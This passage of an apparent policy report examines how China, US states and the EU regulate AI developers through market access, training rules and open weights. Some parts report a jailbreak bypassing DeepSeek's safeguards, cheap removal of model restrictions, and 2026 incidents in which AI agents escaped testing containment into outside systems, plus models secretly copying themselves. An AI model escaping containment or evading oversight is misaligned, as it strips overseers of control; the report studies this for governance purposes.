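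American developers have also excluded themselves from the market. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, though some Chinese programmers used its models through its API. In June 2024, OpenAI told them it would start blocking traffic from unsupported countries on 9 July. Chinese competitors immediately offered to help these customers switch. Some businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

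In September 2025, Anthropic, which already barred users in China, also barred companies anywhere that were more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might use its models to help the military or train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of its 2025 revenue.

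China's filing rules give it no leverage over a company that has decided not to sell there. The rules also cannot have caused OpenAI's original decision, because it launched ChatGPT without China in November 2022, nine months before the Interim Measures took effect. Older Chinese censorship laws may have contributed. These cases therefore don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond if they wanted Chinese customers and Beijing were willing to admit them. Apple does want those customers, since Reuters notes that China provides a significant share of its revenue, and it responded by building a local version.

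### What carries over into exported Chinese models

The rules are much more likely to have shaped models that Chinese companies develop at home and then release abroad, such as the Qwen models that Siemens uses. The national standard requires tests of the model's own answers, so a developer has to train acceptable behaviour into the weights, and anyone who downloads them gets that behaviour too. The test questions must also cover every language the service supports, so a developer whose service in China works in English cannot limit this training to Chinese.

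Independent tests show that political restrictions carry over into models' answers. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). The Chinese models refused far more often, and gave shorter and less accurate answers when they responded. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than where the developer was based. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that a general difference in quality does not explain it.

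The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own servers, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI has an interest in this result because the evaluation was part of a US government effort to promote American AI, but Pan and Xu independently reached a compatible conclusion.

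The restrictions may affect unrelated work. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time in ordinary tests. This rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had intended this, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

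None of these studies can separate the effect of the filing rules from other causes. China censored the internet long before chatbots existed, so a model trained on Chinese websites will reflect official views even without the CAC's filing rules. Developers may also censor more than the regulator asks, to be safe. Most of the evidence on downloaded weights concerns DeepSeek models released before the national standard took effect, though the technical document of February 2024 already contained much the same tests.

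Users abroad who have the weights can remove much of the censorship. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. It reported that the new model answered questions on these topics and still reasoned as well as the original. DeepSeek could clearly afford to make an uncensored version for foreigners too. The Interim Measures do not require it to censor models for users abroad, but its offices and staff are in China, and a version that criticised the Communist Party could get the staff into trouble. Beijing's power over DeepSeek therefore goes well beyond market access, whereas Italy could not get the company to accept that European privacy law applied to it.

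The restrictions that carry over to downloaded Chinese models do not include reliable protection against misuse. CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get round a model's safeguards, and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A European company that downloads a Chinese model may therefore get one that evades questions about Tibet but can easily be used to help commit crimes.

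## US state laws and developers outside the state

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, which gives the state the same kind of leverage over them that the Chinese government has over DeepSeek. No leading developer has its headquarters in New York or Illinois, so those states' leverage depends more on developers wanting to serve customers there. All three states have passed laws on frontier models, and the laws are similar enough that comparing them shows how much the location of a developer's headquarters matters.

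### Whom the laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

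The laws share two thresholds. A frontier model is trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but the main fines apply only to large ones.

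The laws differ in the connection they require between the developer and the state. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), states no such requirement, so read literally it covers any company in the world that passes its thresholds. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's law has no general clause like New York's, but it requires companies to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

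"Deploying" means making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which would include publishing its weights. A Chinese company that lets people in New York download a frontier model has therefore arguably deployed it there.

### What the laws require

The laws mainly require a company to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. None of the three states requires a particular level of safety. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The company may also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

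| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
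| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Fine for failing to register | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. These amounts are tiny for a leading developer. A $1 million fine would have been about 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

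Illinois's audit requirement goes furthest beyond what companies already do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience with the safety of frontier models and bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the company can require that they be viewed on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

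The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. A company with a weak framework could pass. But a company that has promised strong security would have to show the auditor that the security exists, and it could hardly limit that security to Illinois, because the same controls protect the model wherever the company sells it.

### Power over local companies and power over customers

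California has power over local developers regardless of what they sell in the state. Its courts can order a local company to hand over records, and its labour law protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 requires developers to provide a summary every three months of the risks from using their models internally, even if the models never go on sale.

In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without necessary safeguards (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The complaint concerns conduct before any sale, and many of the likely witnesses work in the state. California is using a home government's authority, which the EU lacks over OpenAI's American operations.

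New York can regulate a California company mainly because New Yorkers use its models. The company could in theory avoid regulation by keeping a model out of the state, but it would also have to move any development work it does there.

California's law is poor evidence for market-access leverage, even when companies apply it to customers in other states or countries. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to obey California on many matters even if no Californian used their products.

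### Foreign developers and the problem of enforcement

The large Chinese technology groups easily pass the revenue threshold, because income from shopping, advertising and games counts. The computing threshold is harder to meet. DeepSeek said its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the same estimate as for Llama 4, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 3% of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may have used far more computing, but their developers rarely publish a total. None of the three laws lets officials evaluate a model themselves, as EU law does.

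A European company such as Mistral would also have to pass both thresholds to count as a large developer. For now, most of the out-of-state companies that New York regulates are probably American.

If a Chinese developer did pass the thresholds and ignored New York's law, the state's attorney general would first have to persuade a court that it had authority over the company. This would be easier if New Yorkers had paid for accounts than if they had only downloaded free weights. The state would then have to deliver the legal papers in China, which can take months. If the state won, it could collect from any assets the company had in the United States, but courts abroad generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties.

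Alibaba runs an American cloud business, so it would have much more to lose than DeepSeek, which told Italy's competition authority that it had no offices outside China. Failing to register in New York for a year would cost DeepSeek $365,000, if the state could collect the money.

The RAISE Act bars an unregistered large developer from operating a frontier model in New York, but it does not specify how the state would block a developer that did so anyway. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to stop serving New Yorkers. That order would work only if the company complied, and American websites might continue to offer the model's weights.

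American businesses that host a foreign model do not take on the developer's duties, because the state laws apply to whoever trained the model. The states have no equivalent of the EU rule that can make such a business the provider, so there may be nobody that a state can compel to report on a Chinese open-weight model.

### Withholding a model from one state

Companies have withheld features from individual states before. In 2018, Google did not offer an app feature that matched selfies with paintings to users in Illinois or Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data. Meta switched off some face filters in both states in 2022. But no large developer appears to have publicly threatened to withhold a frontier model from California, New York or Illinois over their AI laws.

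While the RAISE Act was before the legislature in 2025, critics warned that New Yorkers might lose access to the best models. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that developers would have no economic reason to leave.

The arithmetic supports Bores's view. If the hypothetical developer with $10 billion in revenue made 3% of its sales in New York, it would earn about $150 million a year in profit there at a 50% margin. It might spend another $5 million on registration and faster reporting, since it would already have written a framework for California. Withholding a model from one state would also be awkward because many business customers have employees in several. A threat to leave would become more credible if New York demanded something expensive that California did not.

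Developers have so far written company-wide frameworks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents cite California's SB 53 but cover the companies' models in general, whoever uses them. SB 53 requires this scope, so one framework can meet most of the requirements of all three states.

Incident reports are easier to vary by state. A company could send New York a report within 72 hours and California a fuller one 12 days later, but it will more likely prepare one report by the earliest deadline and send it to every state. This fits Bradford's prediction that the strictest rule spreads, though it affects how companies report incidents rather than how they train models.

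The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, an Illinois bill separate from SB 315, would have treated developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules.

### The interstate commerce argument

A state that regulates companies elsewhere in the country faces a constitutional limit that the EU does not. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden such trade, even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which opposes many state AI laws, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that the doctrine remains a serious constraint, although a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed it.

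The leading modern case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), concerned a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but the state produces almost none, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not control how people work outside its borders.

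The Supreme Court rejected the pork producers' argument that effects outside the state make a state law almost automatically invalid. Its older cases had mostly struck down laws that favoured local businesses over outsiders, and California's law treated all pork alike. The producers also argued that the burden on trade clearly outweighed the local benefits. The Court rejected that argument too, by five votes to four, but the majority disagreed on why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh money against a moral concern for animals, while others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six of the nine justices indicated in separate opinions that courts could still weigh burdens against benefits in a suitable case.

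A rule on AI training could closely resemble the pork law. Suppose New York banned the sale of any model whose developer had not removed certain biological data before pre-training. The rule would apply equally to developers in New York and California, and only if they sold to customers in New York. After *Ross*, it would not be invalid merely because the training happened in another state.

The developer's better argument would be about cost. A farmer can build larger pens for some of the pigs, but a developer would need a second training run or would have to give the whole country the model that complies with New York's law. When the compliant version must split off early in development, the rule is more likely to spread, but it also burdens other states more. New York would reply that a pathogen made with a model's help could kill New Yorkers. Preventing those deaths is a more concrete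 local benefit than addressing moral concern for animals on distant farms, so the state would have a reasonable chance of winning, though no court has settled the point.

A state rule would be much harder to defend in court if it covered a model with no connection to the state. *Ross* left room to strike down laws that directly regulate transactions taking place entirely outside the state. California could face this objection if it applied SB 53 to a Texas company whose model no Californian could use. New York's narrower wording may help it in court, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Complying with the three laws' current duties also costs little compared with retraining a model, which makes it harder to argue that the laws burden trade excessively.

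Developers based abroad may also be able to argue that a state law interferes with the federal government's ability to deal with other countries. For this reason, the Supreme Court has been stricter about state rules that affect foreign trade than about those that affect only trade between states. A dispute over a Chinese model would raise this concern more than one over a Californian model.

xAI tried the interstate argument against Colorado's AI Act, a law mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Its April 2026 complaint said that the law reached development and deployment entirely outside Colorado, where xAI had no offices (Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). It objected that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI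 over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Colorado's reply would have been that an effect on a resident is a real connection to the state.

No court ruled on the constitutional claims. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. In May, the governor signed a weaker replacement law. Federal support and Colorado's risk of losing probably helped xAI, but the industry had already been pressing the state to change the law.

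The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the Justice Department's own complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce. Government lawyers may have thought *Ross* had made that argument harder to win, or they may just have preferred another one.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can remove the states' power to regulate AI however the courts rule on interstate commerce, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and President Trump then tried to restrict those laws without Congress.

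President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, including on interstate commerce grounds (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states with such laws. It also asked two federal agencies to consider national rules or policies that might displace state law.

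The order produced much less than it called for. The Justice Department set up its task force in January, but the other agencies missed their March deadlines, and the Commerce Department had not published its list by late June (WLF (2026)). Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy had written to the department in February to complain about the RAISE Act and Colorado's law (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026)).

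In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this.

States kept legislating after the order, with New York amending its law and Illinois enacting its own. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that legislators were returning with narrower bills after governors had stopped broader ones. Colorado retreated, but the law it replaced was much broader than the three state laws on frontier models.

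By the end of November 2026, the White House had published recommendations for a national standard, but Congress had not passed one (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The leading proposal was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws.

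The November elections changed the bargaining by giving Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Illinois's audits could be threatened under the original wording, but would probably survive under a federal floor that didn't require audits. Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

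Any bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so a federal minimum that lets states go further may not satisfy him. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the elections to leave the mixture of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

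The states have prepared for federal legislation. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and both California and New York can accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, a developer can follow federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules also require comparable independent audits.

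### DeepSeek and the state as a customer

States can also use their own spending as leverage. In early 2025, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices, citing the risk that China could obtain data. The bans applied only to those devices, so the public could still use the app.

Purchasing power is a weaker form of market-access leverage because the government controls only its own purchases. It was especially weak against DeepSeek, whose chatbot was free. The state bans also set no conditions that the company could meet to have them lifted. They may have protected government data, but they gave DeepSeek no particular reason to change its models.

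A state could get more from its spending by attaching conditions, such as buying AI services only from developers that let independent experts test their models. A company that wanted a large contract might agree to tests that benefit all its customers. If the condition concerned only a feature or a setting, though, the company could offer the state a special version.

The interstate commerce limit generally does not apply when a state acts as a buyer, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave state procurement alone. However, in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts, because the law conflicted with federal sanctions. A state that used its contracts to punish companies for working with China could face the same objection.

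## How far access rules reach into training, internal use and open weights

California can question a local developer about a model that never goes on sale. The EU's power over a foreign developer depends on the model reaching Europe, although the Commission thinks some duties also cover the months before release. Open weights pose a later problem, because people can keep using them after the developer has left the market.

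### When the EU's duties begin

Suppose a Californian developer starts a pre-training run in January that it expects to exceed 10²⁵ operations. Its engineers start using the model in April, a few American companies get access in June, and Europeans get it in October. Under the AI Act's definitions, the developer normally becomes the model's provider only in October, when it places the model on the EU market.

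The developer may have to contact the Commission long before that, since its notice that it had passed the threshold would be due around January. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* describes notification as a duty for models "to be placed on the EU market", so a developer that had not yet decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it had nothing to report.

The European Commission also considers that a model's lifecycle, and with it the duty to manage risks, begins with the large pre-training run rather than any smaller experimental runs before it. It expects developers to assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. On this view, the Californian company would have to show in October that it had managed the risks since January, including those from its engineers' use of the model.

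If a company cancelled a model's European release, it would usually have no EU duties for that model. The EU's influence over development therefore depends on a later decision to sell the model in Europe.

| Stage | Duties if the developer later sells the model in the EU | Duties if it never offers the model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Small experimental runs | None | None |
| Large pre-training run | Notification; also risk assessment and security, according to the Commission | None |
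| Testing before release | Disputed | None, unless an escape affects the EU market (a Commission official's view) |
| Use inside the company | Risk assessment and security, according to the Commission | None, with two exceptions |
| Access for selected partners | All, once a partner in the EU has commercial access | None, unless a partner builds the model into a product for the EU |
| After withdrawal | Risk assessment while people still use the model, according to the Commission | None |

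### What the research exemption covers

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on an AI model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Putting an AI system into service means supplying it for its first use in the EU, or using it there oneself. Article 2 also exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research.

The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. A developer accused of careless testing can therefore argue both that the Act does not cover the testing and that the model was not yet legally a general-purpose model.

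The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying out a hiring system on actual applicants. "Testing in real-world conditions" describes a planned trial, so the term fits poorly when a model escapes a laboratory test against its developer's wishes, even if the consequences are just as real.

The exemption covers testing only before a model is placed on the market, and the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Suppose a company sells version 5.1 of a model in Germany and is testing version 5.2, which it made by training the same base model further. On the Commission's view, the model is already on the market, so the exemption no longer covers the test. If the company is testing version 6, from a new pre-training run, it can claim the exemption until release. Version 6 may well be more dangerous than version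 5.2, since nobody has used its base model before.

### The information requests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had reached the systems of outside organisations during testing. OpenAI's incident involved Hugging Face, and Anthropic's involved three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

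Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the AI Office's first requests on 9 October. She said the office had sent them to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

Virkkunen was speaking to the AI Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission had called a special meeting of the panel to discuss losses of control, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen also urged companies to release their newest models only after successful safety tests. That advice would not have prevented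 the summer's incidents, which happened during tests.

In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the same three topics without naming any company. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said, and she promised to take all necessary steps to make companies follow the Act.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions, some from the panel, about the incidents themselves. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. Any effect in the EU matters for jurisdiction as well as for the seriousness of the incidents.

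The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December. Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the Commission might open them in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

### The case against applying the Act

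Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew attention to the legal problem, which is that the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", a remark relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

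1. The duties for general-purpose models bind a company that places a model on the EU market.
2. Article 2 exempts testing before the company does so.
3. The incidents happened while the companies were testing models that they had not yet placed on the EU market.
4. An escape does not place a model on the market or put it into service.
5. The Act therefore did not apply to the tests, and the companies could not have broken it by running them badly.

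The fourth premise looks sound. Under the Act, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose agent escapes from a test has not supplied it to anyone. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had gone into service. He thought the law's drafters had never foreseen the problem.

The third premise is easier to attack because it depends on what counts as a new model. If either company was testing a later version of a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission can argue that both versions are the same model, which was already on the market. The AI Office can demand training records, which would show whether the versions shared a pre-training run.

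### The case for applying it

The Commission's side has put forward two arguments, one based on the incident's effects and the other on the developer's duty to assess risks. An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews the argument from effects:

1. The Commission does not enforce the Act during testing.
2. If a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, the Act becomes enforceable.
3. Hugging Face operates globally, and OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU.
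4. The Commission can therefore enforce the Act over that incident.

According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why Europe should care, but the second premise still needs support in the law. Article 2 contains no provision ending the exemption when a test causes harm outside. The Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, but that definition determines which risks a developer must assess once the Act applies, not when the Act starts to apply.

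The argument from effects may also cover only one of the companies. It would not apply to Anthropic if the incidents at the three organisations had no effect in Europe.

People familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Combined with the Commission's guidelines, this gives a stronger argument:

1. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce its risks, including those from its development.
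2. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and later versions from that run are the same model.
3. The company sells a version of the model in the EU.
4. Letting an agent reach outside systems during a test is one of the risks of development.
5. A company that failed to assess that risk properly has therefore broken Article 55, wherever it ran the test.

The first step of this argument rests on the Act's text, and the second on the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A court could decide that a heavily retrained version is a new model, even if it shares a pre-training run with an old one. But the Commission adopted this broad definition in its guidelines in July 2025, a year before the incidents, so it would be hard to accuse it of inventing the definition to catch OpenAI and Anthropic.

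The argument is weaker if the company had not yet sold any version of the tested model in Europe at the time. The Commission would then have to argue that the later release brings earlier conduct under the Act. The company would answer that it could not have broken a duty that did not yet bind it.

A less ambitious position avoids most of this difficulty. When the company releases the model, it has to assess the risks from the model's development, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence about those risks. If the company ignored that evidence, it would break Article 55 on release, whether or not the original test was exempt. This position seems the easiest to defend in court, but it gives the Commission no leverage over a model that the company decides not to sell in Europe.

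OpenAI could also object to the timing. It disclosed its incident in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The AI Office is asking what the companies have changed since then, which gives it evidence about conduct it can more clearly punish.

Both companies signed the Code of Practice, which covers loss of control over a model. Signing does not widen what the law covers, but the companies would find it awkward to argue that containing a model during tests is unrelated to managing its risks.

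If the Commission wins, a condition on European sales will affect how companies run tests in California, which is as far as an access rule can reach. A developer could try to limit this by using a separate pre-training run for models it wants to keep outside the Act. Doing this just to avoid European supervision would be very expensive, so most developers would probably find it cheaper to improve containment.

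### Models that stay inside the company

Some of the most serious risks may arise from models that a company has not released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how a model could secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers or interfere with its successor's training. Apollo, which tests models for such behaviour, argues that outside evaluators who see only the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier.

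Under the AI Act, the Commission regards a model as being on the EU market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The developer then has the same duties as if it had released the model.

A model that checks every answer from a public chatbot before the user sees it would probably meet the condition about products. A model that screens Europeans who apply for jobs at the company would affect their rights. In both cases the Commission could demand documents and evaluate the model. Requiring the company to fix the danger would then make more sense than ordering the model withdrawn from the EU market, since no customer has it.

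It is harder to classify a model that writes the company's software or helps to train the next model. The company could argue that this work is useful but not essential, because its existing products would keep running without it. That argument weakens as models do more of the work. A recital to the Act says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do, which supports a broad reading. But recitals are not legally binding, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

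A company can also keep a large model to itself and use it to teach a smaller one that it sells, a method called distillation. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the smaller model counted as a later stage of the larger one, selling it in Europe would bring the larger one under the Act too. However, the Commission does not count the computing used to train the larger model towards the smaller model's total, which suggests that it sees them as separate. The company could still face the argument that the larger model was essential for providing the smaller one.

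If none of these arguments succeeds, the Act puts no duties on anyone for an internal model, and the AI Office's power to block sales does not apply to it. The Office can still question the company about the models it sells in Europe, and the answers may reveal something about how the company tests and secures its other models.

California's SB 53 does cover such models, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of internal risks. But the companies write these summaries themselves.

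Outside evaluators may soon learn more about internal models than either government. In September 2026, leading AI companies promised such evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest here, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel.

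The companies made the promise voluntarily and can withdraw it. European regulators could make it more durable by treating such access as part of adequate evaluation for models sold in the EU. The AI Office could begin with its questions about outside evaluation.

### Models offered to selected partners

A developer can also release a model to a few chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. The AI Act has no exemption for small releases. The guidelines count copying a model onto a customer's own computers as placing it on the market, so doing this for one bank in Frankfurt could bring the model under the Act.

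The developer then has the same duties as after a public release, including testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. The bank does not take over these duties by using the model. It has separate duties only if it builds the model into an AI system that the Act regulates, such as one for assessing loan applications.

If a developer lets a European university test an unfinished model for safety and report its faults, the developer can argue that this is still development and that it has supplied nothing to the market. The argument would weaken if the university also used the model for its ordinary work.

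If all the partners are outside the EU, the developer usually has no duties under the AI Act, unless one of them sells a product containing the model in the EU and the developer has not clearly ruled this out.

An American company could use Mythos, a model that finds faults in software, to check its own software before selling it in Germany. The German customer would benefit from the model's work but never get the model or any product that contains it. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss this case. The company could say it used the model only internally, while the Commission might answer that the checks were essential to the product. Even if the Commission won, it would be unclear whether Anthropic or the American company had to meet the duties.

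Limited releases are easy to supervise once they fall under the Act, because the developer knows every customer, usually runs the model on its own servers, and can close an account within minutes. An order to withdraw the model from the EU would therefore work much better than it would for a downloadable model. But only European organisations would lose the model, and they may be using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

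The AI Office would have more influence before the first European partner gets access, when the developer still has to show that its tests and safeguards are adequate. But the Office may know little then if the developer has treated the project as purely American and sent no notice.

### Open weights after a withdrawal or a block

Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk does not reduce the developer's duties. The European Commission expects the developer to manage the risks for as long as people use the model, which could be many years after the developer stops offering the weights for download.

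Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can in practice do little except publish a warning or an improved version. The duty to protect the weights against theft then serves no purpose.

Recall orders work when owners can send a product back or the company can disable it remotely, and neither is possible with a downloaded file. A withdrawal order would stop the developer from offering new downloads in the EU, but existing copies would continue to work and spread.

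Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer that uploads it, not the owner of the online repository that hosts the weights. A regulator could still ask a repository to block European downloads, as Hugging Face did for some of Meta's Llama models. The regulator would then have to pursue every other site with a copy, including sites in countries where it has no authority, and a determined user could get around any block with a VPN.

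A person who uploads a second copy of a model does not clearly take on the developer's duties either. The Act's duties arise when a model first becomes available in the EU, and someone who passes on an unchanged model has not developed anything.

People who remove a model's restrictions are also unlikely to become its provider, because removing them takes far less computing than the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold, a third of the computing used for the original training. Perplexity used roughly 40,000 prompts to uncensor DeepSeek's R1. If each had 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take roughly 9 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual estimate (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 40 million tokens). A third of the computing used to train DeepSeek's V3, on which R1 builds, is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 100,000 times as much. Someone could remove safeguards against weapons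 development with just as little computing.

The rule of thumb does not completely protect such a person, because the broader test behind it is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a dangerous model meets this test however little computing it took. If the argument succeeded, the modifier would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for a model with systemic risk. An anonymous programmer outside Europe would probably carry on without complying, though a company that did this openly might comply or stop.

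Regulators have more power over businesses that use open weights in Europe. A hospital or bank that builds a downloaded model into a regulated AI system has legal duties, and a national authority can inspect it or order it to stop using the system. These measures protect the customers of organisations that obey the law, but they offer little protection against a criminal group running the same model in a rented data centre abroad.

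The best time to act is therefore before the developer publishes the weights. A regulator can have a company correct a chatbot after release, but with open weights it may only be able to have the next model corrected. The notice that the developer sends around the start of pre-training could give the AI Office several months to ask what the developer plans to test and what it would do if the model proved dangerous. Yet the Commission's authority is most open to dispute during this period, and the unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase.

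An open-weight developer that complied with the EU's safety rules could spread their effects further than any other developer. Filters and monitoring on the developer's own servers do not apply to a downloaded model, so the developer would have to rely on safeguards inside the weights, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Training a second model without those safeguards would be expensive, and everyone who downloaded the first, in any country, would get them. But the developers best placed to have this effect often earn little in Europe from the models they give away, and may prefer to exclude European users in the licence.

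## Counter-pressure from Washington and Europe's dependence on foreign models

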